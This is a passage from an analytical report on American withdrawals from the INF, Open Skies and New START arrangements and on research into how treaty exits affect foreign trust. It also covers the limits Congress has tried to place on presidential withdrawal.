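| Senate consent | May 1988, 93 to 5 | August 1993, no roll call | December 2010, 71 to 26 |
| In force for the United States | June 1988 to August 2019 | January 2002 to November 2020 | February 2011 to February 2026 |
| Intended duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Ten years, with one extension of up to five |
| Notice needed to withdraw | Six months | Six months | Three months |
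| Reason needed to withdraw | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | None | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests |
| How American membership ended | Withdrawal | Withdrawal | Expiry |

A country leaving the INF Treaty had to describe in its notice the extraordinary events that led it to withdraw. If a country gave notice that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, the members had to hold a conference on the effects, but the conference could not stop the country from leaving.

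### Russia's 9M729 missile

In July 2014 the State Department reported that Russia had broken the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile of a banned range. American officials later identified it as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how they had identified the violation. Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Either test could pass as lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a banned range.

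The tests began in 2008, but the United States did not raise them with Russia until 2013. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, said it had taken years to establish that the missile was ground-launched. Senators Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte asked whether the Obama administration had kept quiet about the tests to protect New START while the Senate debated the treaty. Gottemoeller's explanation is plausible, given how Russia had arranged the tests.

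Russia denied the violation throughout. After the United States named the missile, Russia acknowledged that it existed but said that a test to its maximum range in September 2017 had covered less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés. American and NATO officials stayed away, and the Americans argued that seeing a canister could not establish how far the missile flew.

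Ukraine has since supplied evidence against Russia's denial. According to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had attacked his country with the 9M729, and a second senior Ukrainian official counted 23 launches since August 2025. The Jerusalem Post later reported that, according to Ukrainian prosecutors, one of these missiles flew more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and a flight in 2025 does not prove what the missile could do in 2018. Still, if the prosecutors are right, Russia's account of the missile is very hard to believe.

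Russia also made three accusations of its own:

- The United States tested its missile defences against target rockets whose range fell within the ban. American officials answered that the treaty allowed old rocket motors for research and that the targets had never carried weapons.
- American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The American reply was that a drone returns and lands, whereas a cruise missile destroys itself in delivering its warhead.
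- The Mk-41 launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, as the same launchers did on ships. The United States replied that the system had never fired a ground-launched cruise missile.

The last accusation had the most substance. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that the US Army's Typhon system, developed after the United States left the treaty, uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks from land. So Russia had reason to worry about what the launchers in Romania could do. But the treaty's definition depended on what a launcher had been built or tested to fire, and on that point the American answer was stronger.

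### The exit from the INF Treaty

The Trump administration first tried to bring Russia back into compliance with the INF treaty. In December 2017 it announced a plan that combined talks, sanctions and research into a new American missile, all within the treaty's limits. It promised to drop the sanctions and the research if Russia complied. Many in Congress wanted to go further. The House passed a bill that would have ended the force of the treaty's missile ban in American law if the president found that Russia was not complying, but the final act left that provision out. In the following year's defence act, Congress stated its view that the United States was legally entitled to suspend the treaty.

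On October 20, 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. In December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply. At a meeting in Geneva on January 15, 2019, Russian diplomats offered to show that the 9M729 missile could not fly beyond the treaty's range limit if the Americans showed that the U.S. launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans insisted that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers.

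The United States gave notice on February 2, 2019, that it would withdraw from the INF Treaty, and suspended its obligations the same day, citing Russia's material breach. The suspension removed most of the restraint that the six-month notice period would otherwise have provided. The notice period still gave Russia a last chance to comply. Reuters' *U.S. Suspends Compliance With INF Treaty, Gives Russia 6 Months* (2019) reported that Washington would reconsider if Russia did so, and an American op-ed in The Moscow Times (2019) noted that the United States could still revoke its notice. Russia suspended its participation too, and the treaty ended on August 2.

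Four Democratic senators had introduced a bill to withhold money for a new missile until the administration reported on its diplomacy and found an ally willing to host the weapon. The bill would have limited what the president could do after withdrawing from the INF Treaty, but would not have stopped him from withdrawing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* concluded that he could decide the treaty's conditions for withdrawal had been met, and give notice, without Congress's approval.

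The United States left the INF Treaty because of China as well as Russia's violation. China had never joined and had deployed large numbers of missiles with the ranges the treaty banned. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told senators in 2017 that the limits made it harder to keep up with China. John Bolton, who was national security adviser when Trump announced the withdrawal, had called for it in a 2014 article with John Yoo. Opponents of withdrawal argued that American ships and aircraft could already reach the same targets without breaking the treaty, and that allies might refuse to host new land-based missiles.

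The argument about China weakens the claim that the United States left only because Russia cheated. Even if Russia had complied fully, the Chinese missiles would have remained. An administration that thought the treaty was outdated could use the violation to justify an exit it wanted anyway.

### Why a breach changes what an exit says

In a two-sided arms control treaty, each side's promise depends on the other keeping its own. If one country builds the banned weapon, the other must either observe the limit alone or leave the treaty. Reliable and unreliable governments may both leave, so an observer can learn little about a government's reliability from its decision to do so.

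Invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose a foreign government thinks it equally likely that its partner is reliable or unreliable. It expects a reliable partner to leave a treaty 60 percent of the time after a serious breach by the other side, but only 5 percent of the time without one. For an unreliable partner the figures are 80 and 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a partner who left is unreliable is

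- after a breach: 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.60) = 57 percent;
- with no breach: 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05) = 89 percent.

The first exit moves the observer's estimate by 7 percentage points, and the second by 39. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the second exit moves the estimate more whenever a breach strengthens a reliable partner's reason to leave much more than an unreliable partner's.

Observers must also believe that the breach happened and that it was the reason for leaving. Allies strongly supported the United States' claim that Russia had breached the treaty. In August 2019 NATO declared, in a statement quoted by the U.S. Department of War, that Russia remained in violation despite years of efforts to persuade it to comply. The claim that the breach was the reason for leaving is weaker because of Bolton's earlier views and the argument about China.

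A breach also does not force the injured country to leave. The National Institute for Public Policy (2018), a defence research organisation, argued that tolerating the violation would further damage the credibility of arms control agreements, and urged the government to give notice of withdrawal. Stephen Rademaker, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, had told Congress in 2014 that Russia might welcome an American exit. He thought the United States should make sure that Russia alone bore the political consequences of ending the treaty. Both accepted that Russia had cheated. The case for staying was tactical and did not depend on whether the United States had a right to leave.

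### Missiles after the treaty

In 2019 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would not deploy the banned missiles in any region until American missiles of the same kind arrived there. The United States and its allies rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin also proposed mutual inspections. Russia would show that it had no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and would inspect the American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. By January 2022 Washington was willing to discuss limits and transparency measures, but it broke off the talks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

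Russia ended its declared moratorium on intermediate-range missiles on August 4, 2025. TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium* quotes the foreign ministry, which blamed the movement of American missile systems to Europe and Asia. The US Army had taken its Typhon launchers to the Philippines for exercises in 2024 and to Australia in July 2025. Russia had already abandoned much of its restraint by November 2024, when it used a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine.

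A future president could not restore the INF Treaty by sending a letter, because the treaty between the United States and Russia has ended. Russia would have to agree to a new one, both countries would have to give up missiles they have built since, and the new treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate.

### Leaving the Open Skies Treaty

Russia's violations of the Open Skies Treaty were narrower. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres and barred them near its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. In September 2019 it refused part of a flight over a military exercise. The United States responded by limiting Russian flights, including some over Hawaii. Pompeo also complained that Russia seemed to be using photographs from its flights to choose infrastructure targets in the United States and Europe, although the treaty allowed such photographs.

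On May 22, 2020, the administration gave notice that it would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, without first waiting the 120 days that a recent statute required. France, Germany and eight other European governments said they regretted the decision. They shared the American concerns about Russia but still considered the treaty useful and stayed in it. Their choice makes this withdrawal harder to defend than the one from the INF Treaty. Russia had restricted some flights but still allowed most of its territory to be photographed, so the other members continued to receive much of what the treaty promised them.

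The US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty took effect on November 22, 2020, less than three weeks after Trump lost the election and 59 days before Joe Biden took office. If Trump had given notice two months later, Biden could have revoked the notice. Biden had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, but in May 2021 his administration told Russia that the United States would not return because Russia had not come back into compliance.

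Returning would have been difficult in any case. Galbraith's theory would have let Biden rely on the Senate's 1993 consent, but no court had endorsed the theory. The treaty's commission, which decides by consensus and still included Russia, would probably have had to approve the return. Russia was also preparing to leave. It had asked the remaining members to promise not to pass photographs of its territory to the United States. When it did not get the assurances it wanted, it began its own withdrawal in January 2021 and left on December 18.

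The Open Skies Treaty remains in force among its other members. A later American president might be able to rejoin, but without Russia the flights would no longer cover the country the United States most wanted to observe.

### New START and the limits of a fixed term

New START survived Trump's first term, even though a Democratic president had negotiated it and most Republican senators had voted against it. Its initial ten-year term was due to end on February 5, 2021. Trump's negotiators wanted to bring in China and limit more kinds of Russian warheads, but did not reach an agreement before he left office. Biden accepted a full five-year extension within days of taking office, and it took effect on February 3.

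Biden could extend New START without another Senate vote because the text senators approved in 2010 already provided for an extension. That made New START far easier to continue than the INF Treaty would have been to revive. But a treaty with a fixed term can also end because a president does nothing. If Trump had won the 2020 election and kept the same position, New START would probably have ended after ten years, and no one would have counted that as a withdrawal.

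The extra five years gave the United States less than the treaty had promised. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not allow American inspectors into nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The treaty contained no right to suspend, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, although both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The treaty was still in force, but each side had to rely on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

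New START could not be extended a second time. Putin offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not accept and said he wanted a better treaty that included China. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed keeping the limits in Abu Dhabi as the treaty expired. Axios had reported that they were considering an informal deal to observe the limits for at least six months, but Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said he could hardly imagine an informal extension. The two countries agreed to restore a high-level link between their militaries, suspended since 2021.

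Negotiations on a successor had still not begun by late September, when Peskov said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The United States had sent Russia and China proposals for possible first steps earlier in the year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. China maintains that the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals substantially before it accepts limits. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian arsenals at over 5,000 each.

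On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. It is a political commitment to talk, which has so far taken the place of a treaty with numerical limits. Its text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), says that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It contains no limits on weapons and no provision for inspections. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out that the declaration also set no deadline or format for the talks and made no commitment to a new treaty.

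### Whether decades in force prove that treaties are durable

The Senate's consent to the INF and Open Skies treaties did not stop Trump from withdrawing or require him to seek another vote. The INF Treaty had passed with 93 votes, far more than the 67 it needed, but from an earlier Senate that faced the Soviet Union and not a rising China. Both withdrawals took effect within the presidential term in which Trump gave notice.

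Defenders of treaties can answer that these promises lasted much longer than the Iran deal. The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years, Open Skies for almost 19, and New START for its full extended term of 15. A promise that survives several changes of government is very valuable, even if a president eventually ends it. Much of the INF Treaty's effect also came early, because the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and withdrawing from the treaty later could not undo that.

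That is a good reason to value the treaties, but it is weaker evidence that they lasted because the Senate approved them. For many of those years both governments wanted the limits, and an executive agreement with the same terms might have lasted just as long. By 2007 Russia was complaining that the INF Treaty barred it from missiles that its neighbours could build, and it began testing the 9M729 missile the next year. The treaty stayed in force for another 11 years, and during that time the United States kept to the ban while Russia, according to US evidence, was breaking it.

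## What other governments and publics concluded about American promises

A durable promise helps the United States in a negotiation only if the other government expects it to last. The signalling argument for treaties therefore assumes that foreigners trust treaties more than other agreements; otherwise a president gains nothing from winning 67 Senate votes. The exits since 2017 may have changed how much foreigners trust American promises of any kind. The relevant research uses records of which treaties governments joined after another country left one, and surveys of the public in countries friendly to the United States.

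### Whether breaking one promise weakens the others

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* that a government that breaks one commitment loses credibility on others. The political scientist Robert Jervis replied that this depends on the observer. According to Duck of Minerva, a broken promise affects the credibility of other commitments only for people who believe they are connected, so some observers will care about it much more than others.

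Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argued that a country has several reputations, because governments often keep their promises on one subject and break them on another, and their partners would be irrational to ignore the difference. At the time, the United States was behind on its UN dues but paid its NATO bills. UN officials planned for late payment and NATO officials did not, although each group knew about the US payment record with the other organization.

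They argue that when a country breaks an agreement, other governments should expect less of it only on agreements that it values no more than the broken one and that become harder or easier to keep for similar reasons.

A hypothetical example shows why an agreement's value matters. Suppose a fishing agreement is worth 3 units a year to the United States and an alliance is worth 10, and the same events increase the burden of keeping both. If the burden of each rises to 5, the United States drops the fishing agreement and keeps the alliance. Its ally learns only that the United States won't bear a burden of 5 for an agreement worth 3. If the burden rises to 11 and the United States leaves the alliance, the fishing partner should expect it to leave their agreement too.

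By this reasoning, when the United States abandons a minor partner, its other minor partners have more reason to worry than its major allies do. In an example from Downs and Jones, a few Haitian security men turned back American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince, and an American policy maker reportedly called it a blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone then telephoned Germany to say that its American protection was still in place, since no German official would have thought the two commitments equally important.

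They also expected broken trade and security agreements to do the widest damage, because a recession or a war affects compliance on many subjects. Environmental and human rights agreements have less in common with other agreements. On that view, the exits from the Paris Agreement should have taught NATO members little about American military promises. An AI agreement would have no record at first, so governments would have to judge it by the record on subjects they considered similar, and arms control would be an obvious one.

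Jonathan Mercer, a stronger sceptic, studied reputations for resolve, meaning a willingness to risk war. He concluded that American and Soviet decision makers did not seem to use a government's behaviour in one area to predict its behaviour in another. Downs and Jones agreed with this finding but did not think reputation was irrelevant. They thought it matters most for a new state or a government that breaks sharply with its predecessors, because partners have no separate records of its behaviour in each area.

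An American election can bring in a president who rejects the last one's agreements. If foreigners blame the president for leaving an agreement, a successor can repair much of the damage by taking office. But they may instead blame the division between the parties. Kenneth Schultz argued in 2017 that polarisation, the growing distance between Republicans and Democrats, leads allies to expect large policy changes whenever the White House changes hands. Even a new president with an excellent personal record could do little about that, because allies would still doubt whoever came next.

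### What happened after 222 treaty exits

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023) provides the most direct evidence on how governments respond to treaty withdrawals. It draws on the records of 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010, which include 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals. In 572 cases, one country left while others remained bound. Because one exit makes others more likely, Schmidt concentrated on the 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave.

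For each country and year, he counted how many treaties the country ratified that the departing country had already joined. For example, Canada ratified four treaties in 1975 that the United States had already ratified, so Canada's count towards the United States that year was four. He then compared the counts of the departing country's fellow members with those of countries outside the treaty, before and after the exit.

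The method is called difference-in-differences, and Schmidt illustrates it with an imaginary network of seven states. After the exit, the average number of treaties that two fellow members each join with the departing state falls from 1.5 to 0.5, while the average for four outsiders falls from 1 to 0.5. Schmidt uses the outsiders' fall of 0.5 to estimate the effect of everything else that changed. Subtracting it from the members' fall of 1 leaves a fall of 0.5 treaties per member to attribute to the exit.

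This comparison works only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without the exit, so Schmidt matched members with outsiders that had similar treaty records, trade, power and levels of democracy in the four years before it. He also repeated the calculation as if each exit had happened two years earlier, and found no fall before the real one. That counts against the view that relations were already deteriorating and the exit was only a symptom.

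In the seven years beginning with a country's exit from a treaty, the treaty's other members joined 7.9 percent fewer treaties with that country, relative to outsiders. The gap was 5.3 percent one year after the exit and 9.8 percent four years after it. An average treaty had about 25 members, each of which joined 2.1 treaties a year with the departing country. At that rate they would make about 368 ratifications over seven years, compared with about 339 after an exit. Ten years after the exit, the other members' average was still below its old level, while outsiders' behaviour did not change noticeably.

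Withdrawals are public, so if governments had learned from the exit that the country was unreliable, outsiders should have reacted too. Schmidt explains the difference by direct experience. Fellow members had exchanged promises with the country that left, often have to defend the treaty in public afterwards, and lose out when cooperation breaks down. Outsiders have lost nothing and are not part of the dispute.

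The effect was larger when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when the treaty was the founding document of an international organisation. Leaving an economic or security treaty also reduced later cooperation on human rights and the environment, while leaving a human rights or environmental treaty had a weaker effect on economic and security cooperation. Downs and Jones had expected this pattern, though for a different reason. The spillover shrank when Schmidt removed treaties that belonged to both groups, so it is less certain than the main result.

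He also closely examined one exit, France's 1966 departure from NATO's status of forces agreement. NATO had begun preparing the year before, so the decision surprised no one. President Lyndon Johnson told his officials to avoid recriminations and reprisals. But when Charles de Gaulle said American troops must leave France, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether he also meant those buried in its cemeteries. Some senior American and West German officials pressed for greater concessions to punish France, even at some risk to military cooperation.

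Governments outside NATO reacted differently to the same news. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. Schmidt found no statement by a Japanese official in 46 articles on France and NATO that *The Japan Times* published that March and April. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France until de Gaulle died in 1970, and the number returned to its earlier level by 1972.

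The French recovery suggests that France's allies held de Gaulle responsible. But that recovery seems to have been unusual, because across the dataset the fall was about as large whether or not the departing country changed its leader. So an American president who takes over after an exit should not expect the election alone to repair relations.

These data include none of the exits since 2017, and only nine of the 222 exits they cover were from security treaties. Schmidt excluded informal agreements, such as the Iran deal. He also excluded treaties between two countries, such as the INF Treaty, because the UN's records seldom show which side ended them. The Paris Agreement is the kind of treaty he studied, but it has nearly 200 members, which leaves almost no outsiders for comparison. The UN's records also don't show why a country left, so he could not separate out exits that followed another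 party's breach, as the American exits from the INF and Open Skies treaties did.

Joining a treaty with dozens of members is also a weak test of trust in any one of them. Schmidt's finding is better described as a penalty for offending partners than as a loss of credibility. The United States would face that penalty if it left any binding agreement, whether or not the Senate had voted on it. A Senate vote would help avoid the penalty only if it made leaving less likely.

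Schmidt (2024) later applied the same approach to treaty reform in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*. After an exit, the remaining members reformed the treaty more often, apparently to keep cooperation going. But governments reformed similar treaties with comparable memberships less often, and this decrease was larger than the increase. An exit can therefore slow negotiations that the departing country is still part of.

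### What governments said and what they did

Officials' statements after the United States leaves an agreement are hard to interpret because governments use them to bargain. A government that calls Washington untrustworthy can ask for more in return for its own promises. Changed behaviour is better evidence, but it can also be ambiguous. Downs and Jones distinguish governments that protect themselves against the next broken promise from governments that impose a penalty to change the other side's policy. Only the first kind has necessarily revised its view of its partner's reliability.

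After May 2018, Iran's president claimed that the American exit from the nuclear deal had destroyed mutual trust. That claim could have been a bargaining position. Iran's later proposal to keep its advanced centrifuges in storage is stronger evidence of distrust, because it would have limited Iran's losses if the United States left again. Still, according to Duck of Minerva, polling in 2021 found that a majority of the Iranian public would support both countries returning to the agreement, although many in Iran's elite distrusted Washington.

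The other parties to the deal said they were disappointed but would stay in it. European governments also tried to preserve trade with Iran. In August 2018 the European Union updated a law to forbid European companies from complying with the restored American sanctions. In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain created a company called INSTEX to handle trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed a single transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020, and its owners decided to close it three years later.

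With INSTEX, the Europeans went beyond complaining and changed their behaviour, but it failed in practice because large companies had far more to lose in the American market than they could gain in Iran. The Europeans had reason to reduce their exposure to American decisions but lacked a good way to do it. Continued cooperation with the United States is therefore poor evidence that its partners trust it, since some may have no alternative.

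Governments outside the Iran deal reacted more mildly. Japan said it would be discouraging if the American exit made the deal hard to continue. Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, regretted the decision but said Trump had "foreshadowed that, for a long time". He was treating the exit as one president's campaign promise, which gives little indication of what the next president would do. Schmidt contrasts these responses with that of Gebru Jember Endalew, who chaired the Least Developed Countries Group in the climate negotiations and called an American withdrawal from Paris a "betrayal". However, Japan and Australia depend on American protection, so they had reasons to limit their criticism whatever they thought.

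American commentators most often expected North Korea to draw lessons from the Iran exit. The exit did not stop North Korea from negotiating. Five weeks later, on June 12, 2018, Kim Jong Un met Trump in Singapore and signed a joint statement on denuclearisation. But the statement contained no timetable or inspections and required nothing that Kim could not reverse, so he could sign it without trusting the United States. A government that expected American promises to be short-lived might well prefer such an agreement.

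Russia's behaviour is similarly mixed. It agreed to extend New START, whose limits served its interests, less than three months after the United States left Open Skies. But it also demanded that the remaining Open Skies members withhold their photographs from Washington, so that the United States could not keep getting them after leaving the treaty.

American officials worried most that other governments would not propose new agreements. The intelligence community's 2018 threat assessment warned that allies' doubts about American commitments might lead them to consider "reorienting their policies". Wendy Sherman, who had helped negotiate the Iran deal, feared that other countries would have less reason to trust Washington in future deals. *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick 2022) cites both warnings and notes that they are hard to check. Researchers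 can count the agreements a country leaves, but not the negotiations that other governments decide not to begin. This is one reason to ask people directly what they expect.

### What foreign publics told pollsters

Pew Research Center's survey report *U.S. Image Suffers as Publics Around World Question Trump's Leadership* (June 2017) found that few people outside the United States wanted it to withdraw from climate agreements, and majorities in most surveyed countries opposed its leaving trade agreements. Opinion on leaving the Iran deal was mixed. Favourable views of the United States had fallen across much of the world but risen in Russia.

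Those answers came almost a year before the United States left the Iran deal, so they show what people thought of Trump's proposals, not how they reacted to the exit. They also show that people judge an exit partly by whether they liked the agreement. Someone who thought the Iran deal was a mistake might have considered leaving it a sign of good judgement. And people's general opinion of the United States depends on many things besides its reliability, including who is president.

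Myrick tried to isolate one source of doubt, partisan division, with an experiment on about 2,000 British adults in October 2018, five months after the United States left the Iran deal. One group read nothing about American politics. A second read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagreed on policy, and a third read that they increasingly disliked one another. Everyone then rated six statements on a seven-point scale. The table rewords the three negative statements so that a higher score always means a better opinion of the United States.

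| Statement about the United States | Average with no text | Change after reading about policy disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| It would come to Britain's aid | 4.7 | −0.13, not statistically significant |
| It maintains its commitments to other countries | 3.2 | −0.03, not statistically significant |
| Britain should partner with it in future agreements | 4.3 | −0.18 |
| It will be a reliable future partner | 3.8 | −0.22 |
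| It can be trusted to do what is right | 3.3 | −0.20 |
| Britain should look to it for leadership | 3.1 | −0.17, weaker evidence |

In the first column, most people thought the United States no longer kept its commitments to other countries, even without reading about polarisation, yet most still expected it to defend Britain. Downs and Jones would predict this pattern, since the British could reasonably think that Washington valued their alliance more than the agreements it had been leaving.

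Reading about policy disagreement among Americans made British respondents 7 percentage points more likely to reject the idea that the United States would be a reliable partner. Reading about Americans' dislike of each other had no statistically significant effect on responses to any of the six statements. Myrick concludes that the British worried more about unpredictable policy than about hostility among Americans, and more about future agreements than existing ones.

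The measure on coming to Britain's aid fell by 0.13 and the one on future partnerships by 0.18, a difference too small to support a firm conclusion that existing and future agreements were affected differently. All the effects were modest, though the text only reminded people of something many already knew.

Webley-Brown and Sukin's *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?* (2025) reports a broader experiment, run in August 2024 with about 6,000 people in Australia, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants were asked to imagine the year 2028 and read a description of an American government with randomly chosen features. The president could be a Democrat or a Republican, and moderate or very partisan. Either party could control Congress, and the public could be highly polarised or not. Participants then rated how favourably they viewed this government and how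 reliable its promise to protect their country from nuclear threats would be. Americans rated its promise to protect allies instead.

| Feature of the imagined government | Effect on favourable views, in percentage points | Effect on belief that its nuclear promise is reliable, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Highly polarised public | −17.6 | −5.3 |
| Very partisan president | −14.6 | −4.0 |
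| President and Congress from different parties | −8.7 | −4.0 |
| Democratic instead of Republican Congress | +4.1 | No clear effect |
| Democratic instead of Republican president | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The president's party made almost no difference, which fits Schultz's argument better than the idea that foreigners distrust one party. Some participants gave the same reason as Schultz, including one who wrote that polarisation could make allies "worry about future shifts in leadership or partisan reversals". A smaller repeat of the experiment in June 2025, after Trump had returned to office, produced broadly similar results among 1,590 people in the United States and Britain. The article has since appeared in *International Studies Quarterly*, according to Oxford DPIR's *America’s deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds*.

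The figures call for some caution because they combine American answers with foreign ones and come from a survey in English, which probably produced unusual samples in India and Israel. Respondents also read that a very partisan president held "extreme" beliefs, so some of their reaction may have been to extremism rather than party loyalty. Webley-Brown and Sukin calculated their margins of error by treating each country as a cluster. That method is unreliable with only five clusters, so the smaller effects are less certain than they appear.

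Public polarisation lowered favourable views of the US government by more than three times as much as it lowered confidence in American protection. Foreigners can evidently dislike how the United States is governed and still expect it to keep an important promise. Polls that measure only general opinion of the country could therefore exaggerate the damage to its credibility.

### Whether foreigners notice the legal form

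Neither experiment tested the effect of legal form. Myrick asked about agreements and commitments in general, and Webley-Brown and Sukin asked about nuclear protection without saying whether a treaty promised it. No experiment appears to have described the same American promise to some foreigners as a treaty and to others as an executive agreement or a political commitment, and asked how long they expected it to last.

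Related experiments have mostly tested how people judge their own leaders. Chaudoin, in *Promises or policies?*, told people that their leader had broken a trade agreement. Those who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little, and only people with no opinion on trade cared much about the inconsistency. Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024), in *Do Pledges Bind?*, are more optimistic about climate targets. They argue that voters dislike backing down from treaty commitments, and that a clear target helps voters see which politicians would back down. Both studies concern domestic pressure on a government. A foreign government might count on that pressure, but only if it knew about it and thought it would continue after an election.

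Commentators often assume that foreigners care about the legal form of American promises. *Trump's Iran Deal is Built to Fail*, an opinion article in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, blames Washington's credibility problem partly on its habit of using executive agreements instead of ratified treaties, and otherwise on the president's capriciousness. What governments asked for only partly supports this assumption. The Philippines wanted a Senate vote on military bases and Iran suggested a statement from Congress, but Iran also wanted its stored centrifuges as a safeguard that did not depend on Congress.

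An experiment on legal form would be fairly cheap to run, and it would be most useful with officials who negotiate agreements, since few members of the public know the difference between a treaty and an executive agreement. It would also need to vary how divided the two parties were over the promise, because a foreign official who trusts a treaty more may be responding to bipartisan support rather than legal form. If so, that official should trust an executive agreement with the same support just as much, and should lose confidence in an old treaty once one party turns against it.

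## Statutes that restrict withdrawal and statutes that carry out a promise

A foreign government that doubts whether an American promise will survive an election may want Congress to pass a law as well. One kind of law forbids or delays the president's withdrawal from an agreement. Another writes the agreement's duties into American law, so companies and agencies must meet them even if the president withdraws. The executive branch considers the first kind unconstitutional, and no court has decided whether it is right. Courts regularly enforce the second kind, though a president who dislikes such a law has several ways around it.

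### The 120-day rule for Open Skies

In 2019 the House Armed Services Committee proposed a ban, with a few exceptions, on using defence money to leave the Open Skies Treaty. The Justice Department objected, and Congress passed a weaker rule, section 1234 of the defence act for fiscal year 2020, which did not give Congress a vote on withdrawal. It required the secretaries of state and defence to notify four congressional committees at least 120 days before the United States gave notice to the treaty's other members. The secretaries also had to certify that leaving served national security and that they had consulted the other members.

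On May 22, 2020, the two secretaries made both certifications, but the administration notified the treaty's members the same day. The Democratic chairmen of two House committees called this a "direct violation" of section 1234, according to the American Society of International Law. Congress took no formal action after the exit.

If Trump had waited the 120 days, the exit could not have taken effect before March 19, 2021, and Joe Biden would have had two months in office to revoke the notice.

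The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, had advised that Trump could ignore the waiting period. *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) gives the office's reasons. The Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out treaties and conducting diplomacy, and a notice of withdrawal is a diplomatic message. If Congress could delay the message, the office argued, the country would no longer speak with one voice. The office also knew of no earlier law that had prohibited or delayed a withdrawal, and no treaty that had stayed in force because Congress overruled a president who wanted to end it.

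The opinion relied heavily on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The Court held that the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognise, and that the statute forced him to contradict his own policy. But the Court declined to endorse the government's broader claim that the president has exclusive power over diplomacy, and the Office of Legal Counsel's argument depends on something close to that claim.

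### Three levels of presidential power

A court would probably start with the three-category framework that Nevitt and Patel applied to the UN climate convention. Justice Robert Jackson set it out in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | An exit that fits |
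|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | Strongest | Reagan ended an air services agreement with South Africa, as a 1986 sanctions law required |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain, and often settled by past practice | George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
| Forbidden it | Weakest; the president wins only if Congress has no power to interfere | Trump left Open Skies without waiting 120 days |

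Most withdrawals since 1900 belong in the middle category, so they are evidence of what presidents may do when Congress has not objected, and much weaker evidence that a president can defy a law. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith made this point in 2019 about a proposed law on NATO. They thought a president's authority would be "much less certain" if Congress barred withdrawal, according to *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023).

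The executive branch can reply that the Supreme Court has found other exclusive presidential powers that the Constitution does not mention. One is the power to dismiss senior officials, whose appointments, like treaties, need the Senate's consent. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Court again described a core of presidential power that Congress cannot regulate, but it did not list leaving treaties among the examples.

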